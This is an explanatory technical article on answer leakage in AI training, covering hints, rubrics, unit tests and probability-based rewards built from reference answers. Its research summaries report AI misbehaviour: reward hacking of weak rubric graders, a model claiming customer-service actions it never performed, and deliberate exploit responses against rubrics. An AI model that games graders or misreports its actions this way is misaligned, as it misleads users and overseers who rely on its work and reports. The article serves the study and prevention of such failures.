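# Answer leakage from training checks built with the reference answer

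## What a privileged check is and when it leaks the answer

Answer leakage, in the training of AI systems, happens when information about the correct answer reaches a model by some route other than solving the task. Developers often supplement the right-or-wrong mark with hints, rubrics, tests, critics and graders. The person or model that writes these may well be able to see the solution, and part of it can end up in what they write. The model being trained may then learn to pick up that part instead of learning the skill, and its training scores rise for a reason that no longer applies once the hint or grader is removed.

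The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or next action. The *reference answer* is the answer or worked solution that the trainers have and treat as correct.

### One mark for thousands of tokens

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the dominant way to give language models reasoning ability since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in 2025. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the objective of training from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. The policy writes an attempt, a program compares its final answer with the reference answer, and the attempt earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

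Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an *advantage*, which is the difference between its reward and the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes every token of an above-average response more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely. If two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including any mistakes in a response that reached the right answer.

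A yes-or-no mark, which holds at most one bit of information, gives a model very little to learn from. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that an attempt yields a fixed number of bits, however long it runs, and compares this to learning chess by playing whole games without a coach. A model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a mistake in the arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical attempt at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools routinely run past 100,000 tokens, and if such an attempt fails because of one bad call at the third turn, the dozens of sound steps after it get the same penalty as the bad call. When every attempt in a group fails, all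 the advantages are zero and learning stalls, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out.

An *auxiliary check* is any signal beyond the final mark that trainers use to train or oversee the policy. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, on assigning credit more finely or on closely related signals. Some of these signals need no outside help. In one method from *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model locates the faulty step in a failed attempt, returns to it and tries several continuations. But a half-finished solution is easier to judge if you know the correct answer, so many designs use the reference. Robert and Qader count more than 200 works in one branch alone, on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model reads extra material such as the solution and grades the policy's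 tokens.

### Privileged information and legitimate information

The idea of a helper who knows more than the learner predates today's language models. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, observed that machine learning gave the teacher no important role, whereas human teachers supply explanations, comments and comparisons. They called their approach *learning using privileged information*, having earlier called such material hidden information. The learner trains on triples (x, x\*, y) instead of the usual pairs (x, y), and x\* is unavailable at prediction time. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the paper, gives a medical example in which x is a patient's current symptoms, y is the outcome of a treatment after a year, and x\* is how the symptoms developed over three months. Although x\* is unavailable when a new patient arrives, it may help in training because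 it shows something of how earlier patients with those symptoms came to do well or badly.

A check is *privileged* when it or its author has access to information of this kind. With language models, the extra information is often the reference answer itself or a solution that ends in it. This reveals more than three months of symptoms would, because symptoms midway through an illness are only evidence about how it will end.

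The term leakage comes from data mining. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) defined it as letting in facts about the quantity to be predicted that "should not be legitimately available" to the person or program building the model. Its rule, as *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) still words it, is that a predictor may use only what it will legitimately have when it predicts. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts hypertension and whose inputs include whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. The model looks accurate but is useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where every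 paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage.

The two traditions are compatible if we separate learning from prediction, even though one recommends information that the other forbids. This separation is the core of the remedy that Kaufman and colleagues propose. A learner may use privileged information to learn a rule, but it must be able to apply the rule without that information. A policy makes its predictions at deployment, when it has a question and perhaps some tools, but no reference answer. A privileged check does no harm as long as what the policy learns from it still works at deployment.

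### Four routes from the answer to the policy

The most obvious way for the answer to leak is through **text that the policy reads**, such as a hint, a probing question or a visible test. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), models received hints in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent runs errands such as putting a pepper shaker on a countertop. Every hint ended with the reference agent's last action, which completes the errand. Models often tried that action first, as if they were already one step from success. In customer-service tasks, the hints contained order numbers, prices and refund amounts, and a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, often told the customer it had carried out an operation when it had not.

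Banning the answer from the text does not fully prevent this kind of leak. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote short hints from reference solutions under instructions not to include the final answer. An audit of 1,200 problems found no copied answers, but it found hints that gave away something equivalent at rates from 0.08% to 4.17%, depending on the kind of hint and the model that wrote it. Only a teacher was given the hints in that experiment, but the same wording would leak just as much in a policy's prompt.

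**A score that rewards the policy** can leak the answer without any text. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026), a policy facing an ambiguous request asks questions, and an oracle that knows the intended meaning replies and credits the questions that resolve something. The oracle can leak the answer through text if its reply reveals more than it credits the question for resolving. It can also credit a question that resolved nothing, presumably because a vague question seems specific to a reader who already knows the answer. The paper tests for this with a policy that is built to resolve nothing and words its questions to win credit, so any credit it earns is undeserved. Training on such a score would reinforce questions worded this way. The policy also receives numbers from a privileged critic, a network that sees the answer while predicting how an unfinished attempt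 will score.

With **training data that the policy imitates**, the reference answer affects how the solutions are written, before training starts. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems in two ways, from the problem alone and with the answer shown alongside a request to reach it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on the answer-shown solutions scored 78.9%, against 95.1% for the other. Filtering for correct answers could not have caught the difference, because every solution in both sets had the right one. The answer-shown solutions more often stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning (47.4%, against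 26.6% of the others), and the copy trained on them kept this habit on test problems where it had not been shown the answer.

Leakage through **the gradient of a teacher's targets** is the hardest to see. In on-policy self-distillation, only the teacher reads the solution. It supplies a probability for each next token, and training pulls the policy toward those probabilities. Because the probabilities depend on the solution, so do the policy's updates. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes output from a model trained this way. Partway through a calculation, the model writes that its result may be wrong because "the reference solution says" otherwise, although its input contained no reference solution.

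### Leaking and letting wrong answers through

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one way for RLVR to fail, in which the model finds solutions that pass verification without being correct, for example by exploiting weak test cases. The fault there is a lax check, which is different from answer leakage. Suppose a policy must write a function that sorts a list, and the only test is that the output is as long as the input. A function that returns the list unchanged will pass, even though the test reveals nothing about the correct program. Now suppose the policy can read a test that requires [3, 1, 2] to come out as [1, 2, 3]. It can write a function that only returns [1, 2, 3] for that input, which is the correct output but is copied from the test.

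The distinction matters because fixing one fault can worsen the other. Adding test cases makes a lax check stricter, but each added case reveals another answer if the policy can read its expected output. A single verdict can also have both faults. The oracle that credits a vague question has accepted something it should have refused, possibly because it has the answer. One way to test for this is to ask whether an equally careful grader without the answer would have given the same credit.

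### How much a check gives away

Information theory has a measure for this. Write Q for the question, A for the reference answer and C for the check in the form in which the policy meets it. The *conditional mutual information* between check and answer, given the question, is

$$I(C;A\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,C)$$

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty that remains after reading the question and subtracts what remains after reading the check as well. The result is zero when, for a given question, the check is equally likely to read any particular way whatever the answer.

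Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, 12, 15, 18 and 21, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Someone who can see the answer writes a visible check that says "make sure that everything pairs off" when the answer is even and "make sure that you counted the one left over" when it is odd. Both sound like sensible advice, and neither states the answer. But a policy that has learned this pattern can rule out two of the four candidates, which leaves log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The check has leaked 1 bit and raised the success rate of a guess from 25% to 50%. GRPO would reinforce using the cue because, among responses that merely guess, those that use it are right twice as often and so score above their group's average more often.

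How much one leaked bit helps a guesser depends on the number of possible answers. If the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, the uncertainty is about 10 bits, and the same parity cue raises the chance of a correct blind guess only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The measure is also an average over questions, so it can hide large leaks on a few of them. If 4% of the hints for four-answer questions gave the answer away entirely and the others gave away nothing, the mean leak would be only 0.08 bits.

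Under this definition, no check can leak anything to a perfect reasoner, because a mathematics question normally fixes its own answer and H(A | Q) is then zero. The quantity makes sense only relative to a policy that cannot yet work out the answer, with the probabilities representing that policy's uncertainty. Yang and colleagues take this view when they apply the measure to a teacher's targets. They treat the solution as uncertain because the student can neither see it nor derive it with certainty from the question, and *DemoPSD* (2026) follows them. The same check therefore leaks less as the policy improves. If a policy already puts 97% on the right answer and 1% on each of three others, a check can leak at most about 0.24 bits.

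### The answer inside every correctness mark

Every correctness mark needs the reference answer, so using it is not itself a fault. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the reward in RLVR as r(o, a), a function of the output o and the reference answer a. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list plain GRPO as free of leakage risk. Whether a check leaks the answer depends on what it passes to the policy besides the verdict.

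Even a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the policy some information about the answer. A policy that guesses 15 on the four-answer question and then learns whether it was right gains 0.81 bits on average, nearly as much as the parity cue supplies. But the verdict concerns only the answer the policy proposed, and it comes too late to raise the score of that attempt. The cue comes before the policy answers, and it works on every question that has such a check attached, including questions the policy has never seen. A policy that learns to read the cue can therefore score higher throughout training, but the habit is useless afterwards. Verdicts alone can let a policy memorise the answer to a question that training repeats many times, but that is ordinary overfitting, and testing on fresh questions reveals it.

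A second experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that exposure to the answer is not the main cause of the damage. They left the answer visible to the model that wrote the solutions and changed only the instruction. When the prompt no longer asked for reasoning that arrives at the given answer, the loss on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 1.3 or 0.7, depending on the wording. Privileged access can also fail to help. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found that students of teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as or better than students of otherwise identical teachers that saw a worked solution.

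## Questions, hints, rubrics and tests written with the answer in view

*Answer-conditioned generation* means writing a check with access to the reference answer. The writer, a person or a model, reads the question and the answer, then decides what the check should cover, how specific to make it, and how to word it. The answer can influence each of these decisions even if the writer doesn't intend to reveal it. Checks for different answers then tend to differ, and a policy trained on enough of them can learn to infer the answer from the check.

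Suppose each equation in a set has either two or three solutions, with equal probability, and the policy can't tell which. The usual mistake is to divide both sides by x, which loses the solution x = 0. A writer who sees that the answer is three may well add the question "Did you divide by something that could be zero?", but seldom has a reason to when the answer is two. If the question accompanies 60% of the three-solution equations and 10% of the others, then by Bayes' rule an equation with the question has three solutions with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Without the question, the probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Any good tutor might ask this question, yet its presence or absence leaks an average of 0.21 bits about the answer. The question may also help legitimately by reminding the policy to check for zero, and the training score rises whether the policy uses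 it that way or to infer the answer.

### Sentences written to fit a label

The clearest early evidence comes from natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) by reading photo captions and writing three sentences about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. They knew each sentence's label before they wrote it, much as the writer of a check knows the answer.

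Two groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf program based on single words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information about the label that the hypothesis must contain to allow such accuracy. With three equally common labels the uncertainty is 1.58 bits, and 67% accuracy requires the hypothesis to supply at least 0.34 bits.

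Much of this information was in single words. Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label went with a given word:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

All 52 hypotheses they counted with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those with "sleeping", a quick way to contradict a caption about people doing something. Of those with "tall", 93% were possible but not certain, because workers added details that the caption left open. Of those with "instrument", 90% were true, because workers wrote true sentences using vague words where the caption might have had a specific one such as "guitar". True sentences were also short, presumably because workers made many of them by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions, whose worked example contained "animals", "outdoors" and the phrase "to catch a stick".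 *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction, and attributed this to how easy it is to negate a caption.

A classifier can do well without the premise for other reasons, though. Poliak and colleagues tested such a classifier on ten datasets, and it beat guessing the most common label on six. One of the six was built by applying templates to older annotations. The classifier scored 86.6% on it, against 65.4% for guessing, largely because general knowledge is enough to tell whether experts or a campaign are sentient. But the largest relative gains were on SNLI, and the classifier did no better than guessing on three of the five datasets where people labelled sentences they had not written.

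Models trained on the full task also learned the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples to fix this can create new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in the other two classes, so it becomes a cue for them.

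Language models now write many checks, and they leave stronger traces of the answer than crowd workers did. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the crowd workers' instructions and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, against 72% for one trained on the human-written hypotheses. By Fano's inequality again, the minimum leak rises from 0.45 bits to between 0.86 and 1.30 bits. The models often reused phrases. For example, "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs produced with GPT-4. The cues also carried over from one writer to another. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, which was better than it did on new human-written ones. Using a different model to write the checks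 may therefore not remove a cue that a policy has already learned.

### Hints and probing questions in the prompt

A policy that reads a hint or a probing question can pick up any cue in its wording. The household hints described earlier, which ended with the action that finishes the errand, are an extreme case that anyone would notice after reading a few. The leak in the inference data is harder to notice. "Nobody is in the pool" is an ordinary sentence that doesn't state its own label, and the pattern appears only across many examples. A policy in training sees many examples and is rewarded each time it guesses the pattern correctly. An audit that checks hints one at a time for copied answers would miss this kind of leak.

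A probing question can leak information about the reference answer through its timing alone. Suppose a checker compares the policy's draft with the reference answer and asks "Are you sure about the third step?" only when the draft is wrong. The policy can learn to change its answer whenever it is questioned, without learning to find the mistake. When there are only two possible answers, switching from the wrong one always gives the right one, so the policy earns full marks in training. After deployment, users also question correct answers, and the policy would change those too.

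### Solution openings that the policy is meant to see

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives the policy part of a solution. It addresses problems on which every attempt fails, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Given 32 attempts per problem, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the mathematics problems in DAPO-MATH-17K. The method, *Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, adds the opening of a trusted solution, often human-written, to the prompts for hard problems and instructs the policy to build on it. Training also includes the same problems without the opening. The policy gets credit only for text it writes itself and is never trained to imitate the supplied opening.

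The risk is that the policy learns only to finish solutions that somebody else has begun. Qu and colleagues argue that the skill transfers because of how reasoning models use the opening they are given. Solving a hard problem requires reaching a promising position and then finishing from it, and guided attempts train the finishing. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, includes a sample attempt in which the model restates the supplied facts in its own reasoning before continuing. Models also go back and reconsider what they were given. The positions from which the policy learns to continue therefore overlap with positions it might reach unaided, and without the opening it only has to reach one of them.

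Qu and colleagues report that the method solved 10% more of the hard training problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent mathematics competitions, single-attempt accuracy reached as much as 58%, compared with 48% for the model before training. Ordinary training would probably have produced some of that rise too, but reading the openings can't explain it, since the competition problems had none. The earlier version reports that an opening which makes the problem much easier inhibits transfer, and it recommends the shortest one that yields some correct attempts. The copies without an opening presumably help as well, because the model can't earn reward on them by relying on one.

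### Rubrics drafted from a reference response

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for an open-ended answer, such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy". A grading model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. The policy normally receives only this number, so it cannot copy from the rubric. But a rubric drafted from a reference response can require whatever that response happened to contain, including points an equally good response would leave out. Over many updates, the policy can learn what reference responses usually contain and include all of it.

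In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection whose makers generated the criteria automatically from reference responses. They trained the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice in each field, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which had no part in training, graded the same responses against the same rubrics. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

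To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which it had gained credit in the previous 25 training steps were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

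These failures come from lax grading, not from the reference response. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, a grader gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In 35%, it credited something the response had not stated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The proportions were almost the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

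In a second comparison, judges drawn from the panel's models compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The contents of the rubrics themselves may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a statement to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

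Drafting from a reference response could produce this imbalance, because the response shows what a good answer contains but little of what a bad one might. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that a writer can list what an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench partly supports this explanation, since physicians wrote its criteria and 76.1% of the weight still goes to the presence of something. The difference between 76% and 90% might come from the reference responses, the choice of prompts, or the use of a model as the writer. Measuring how much the reference adds would require rubrics written for the same prompts by the same model with the references hidden.

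The study also measures how far a policy has absorbed a rubric it cannot see. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and calculated how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training even though the reward kept rising.

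### Rubrics written without the answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, found that rubrics were not hard to exploit even when their writers never saw the answer, which suggests that seeing the answer is not the main source of trouble. Each of the benchmark's 169 tasks pairs a closed packet of evidence with a question that the packet cannot answer, so an honest response has to say so. A certificate for each task lists what a response may and may not claim. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence alone. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and tries to write a response that scores well by any means. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this response and an honest one, and Opus 5 compares the attack with the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if the attack breaks the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest response.

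The question in one task required a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the packet reported no prevention trials. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. The attacker asserted 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response, which explained that the evidence didn't support any estimate, scored 36.

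Across eleven rubric writers and 150 tasks, the exploitation rate ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues selected because at least two of three reference writers had already failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. When they asked three of the writers to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful handling of evidence, the rates on these harder tasks fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%.

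The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether a response breaks the certificate. Qin and colleagues varied only that model on 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, keeping the same GPT-5.5 attacks and the scores already given. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged. The range of 8% to 26% is based on Opus 5's decisions, so it may well be too low, but the study doesn't establish which of the three models judges best.

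These failures come from mistaken or missing criteria. They cannot be answer leakage, because the rubric writers never saw a certificate. The only rubrics that withstood every attack (45 out of 45) were ones that followed the certificates. This result is partly built in, because the same certificates defined what counted as a violation. But it shows that a rubric can be better when its writer knows the answer, provided the policy gets only a score from it.

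Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria without a reference answer. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only for "Paris", so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and an independent judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the response loses marks, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired responses, the resulting rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

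Each repaired criterion must state the facts or values a grader needs. This makes grading more exact, but it also puts parts of the answer in the rubric, even though nobody supplied a reference. The rubric is safe if only the grader sees it, but it would leak those parts if a developer also pasted it into the policy's prompt as guidance.

### Unit tests fitted to one program

Test suites for code often get their expected outputs by running a reference solution. Anything that solution does then becomes a requirement, whether or not the task calls for it. If the task is to return the most frequent letters in a word and the reference happens to list ties alphabetically, a test with a tie will reject a correct program that lists them in order of appearance. A policy that can read the tests may copy the expected outputs, as in the sorting example earlier. A policy that gets only the score can't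 copy them, but it still gets more reward for programs that make the same choices as the reference than for others that are equally correct.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of how common such faults are, although its experiment was about a different problem. "Leaky" in the title means that the tests let some wrong programs through. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same tasks. Zhang trained one group of models on reward from the original tests and another on reward from the generated ones, with the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance.

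In the main family of models, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Zhang classified all of them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model's competence. Some generated tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out or accepted only one of several conventions, and some programs ran into resource limits. Zhang's first set of rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%, but the share fell as Zhang examined the failures more closely. A developer who assumed the generated tests were correct would have blamed the model for many faults in the tests.

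Rewarding wrong programs did surprisingly little harm. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more training reward than the others but ended only 0.2 points behind on new tasks. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. The policy also did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Programs that passed wrongly made up 14.5% of the rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. Zhang then sampled from the untrained models on eleven tasks or groups of outputs where a wrong result kept earning reward. On nine of them, the same wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' wrongly accepted programs as among the trained models'.

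The way GRPO assigns credit helps explain this. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour either. All the credit goes to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with any pass. The finding held in two other model families, but all the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The study also covers only lax tests, so it doesn't show that a policy would ignore an answer it could read.

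### Shortcuts that work on many prompts

Exploitation grew steadily in the rubric study with the weak grader but did not grow in the MBPP study. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that such outcomes depend on how many prompts share the same accepted wrong response. They trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a verifier that accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer for each. They varied how many multiplications shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, and kept the verifier's overall error rate fixed.

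Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. After training, the figure was 2.5% when a different wrong answer was accepted for each problem and 16.0% when the same one was accepted for all 64. This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them. Training on the other 63 problems therefore suppresses a wrong answer that is accepted on only one, but nothing suppresses a wrong answer that is accepted on all of them. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

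The suppression is clearer than the growth. With the shared answer, the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median below the starting level, though a larger learning rate produced strong growth in all ten. Li and colleagues offer their account only as a hypothesis about the larger studies, but it fits them reasonably well. A wrong program for one MBPP task seldom helps with another, while an answer that mentions the right topic and leaves the details vague can get credit from a weak grader on almost any medical question.

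If the hypothesis is right, answer-conditioned writing is especially risky when a single model produces all the checks. The sentences that GPT-4 wrote to fit a label used the same few phrases thousands of times, and a policy can exploit a cue that recurs like this on many prompts. No experiment has tested this for hints or probing questions. Li and colleagues did find that it matters which errors are repaired. Two repairs to their verifier removed the same number of wrong answers, but the policies trained afterwards differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. This is a reason to look first for the mistakes that a model makes on many prompts.

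## Scoring the policy's unfinished answer against the reference

An *answer probe* doesn't need an author, unlike the hints, rubrics and tests of the previous section, whose authors may see the answer. The trainer stops the policy partway through an attempt, makes it give a short answer immediately, and scores that answer against the reference. The attempt then continues without the forced answer. Unlike a single score at the end, scores from several points can show which steps brought the policy closer to the right answer.

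Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, force an answer at the end of every reasoning step. They append an instruction to stop reasoning and answer, and the model writes up to 64 tokens, choosing the most probable one each time. The first step at which the forced answer matches the reference is the *commitment point*:

$$c(y;x)=\min\{t : F(x,y_{1:t})=a^{\star}(x)\}$$

In this notation, x is the question, y₁:ₜ is the first t steps of the response, F is the forced answer and a\* is the reference answer. In one grade-school mathematics problem, the model wrote six more steps after the commitment point. Parekh and Goyal used these readouts only to label steps for an activation probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal states. The policy never saw the instruction. A forced answer can match the reference by luck, so on multiple-choice questions the commitment point may come before the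 model has worked anything out.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A forced answer is either right or wrong. For a finer reading, the trainer can place the reference answer after the policy's reasoning and calculate how probable the policy finds it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this probability as the reward, in place of a program that checks the answer. With reasoning z and a reference answer y\* made up of tokens y\*₁, y\*₂ and so on, the reward is

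$$r=\pi_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x,z)=\prod_j \pi_\theta(y^{\star}_j\mid x,z,y^{\star}_{<j})$$

When only one form of the answer is correct, the probability reward has the same objective as an ordinary right-or-wrong mark. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would correctly answer 15 in 30% of tries. An exact-match check gives 1 in those tries and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.3, while the probability reward is 0.3 every time. The probability reward makes the update less noisy, but the same reasoning gets the highest average reward under both.

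Answers in ordinary prose are harder, because one unexpected word can ruin the product. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where the first is 0.05. The product rises fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, although little has changed. The mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550, so Yu and colleagues use the mean. They also subtract r′, the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all, and keep the result between 0 and 1:

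$$\hat r=\text{clip}(0,1,\;r-r')$$

The subtraction is meant to remove credit for answers that are easy to guess from the question. Under GRPO, it changes how responses compare only when some response scores below r′ and clipping raises the negative difference to zero. Otherwise, r′ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, because it is the same for every response to a question.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports how well this reward separates answers that humans labeled right from those they labeled wrong. It uses ROC-AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On general questions, the mean token probability reaches about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model trained to check answers. It still gives correct paraphrases too little credit, because it measures the probability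 of the reference's own wording. A policy can therefore gain by reasoning toward that wording, much as it can learn from a rubric what reference responses usually contain.

### Rewarding progress at each step

None of these rewards gives the policy a reason to state its answer early, because the trainer reads the probability only once, after all the reasoning. But they also can't say which step helped. For agents that search or use tools over several turns, *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a reward for the *information gain* of each turn, which is the rise in the probability of the reference answer. With hₜ for everything up to the end of turn t, and L for the number of tokens in the answer, the formulas are

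$$p_t=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_t,a_{<j})\Big)^{1/L},\qquad \mathrm{ig}_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$$

The reward for each turn except the last is the amount by which it raises the probability of the reference answer. The last turn gets the ordinary reward for the final answer. A search that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40 gets a reward of 0.30, and if the next search returns nothing useful, its reward is about zero.

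An attempt can collect these gains and still end with a wrong answer, because a turn that makes the reference answer much more probable earns credit even if another answer remains more probable at the end. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence in this way, adds up the gains in each of 3,972 attempts. The mean total was 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong answers in the right format. These totals aren't on a plain probability scale, where the rise could never exceed 1. The difference between them is only weak evidence that the gains measure good searching, because, as *CIGPO* acknowledges, easier questions may produce larger gains.

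Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, apply a similar idea to steps of written reasoning, arguing that a reward read only at the end can favour flawed logic that happens to reach the answer. The policy first writes several solutions with the answer in view, and the one that makes the reference answer most probable becomes the model solution. The reward for step i of a normal attempt is

$$r(z_i)=\max_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,p_i)-\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

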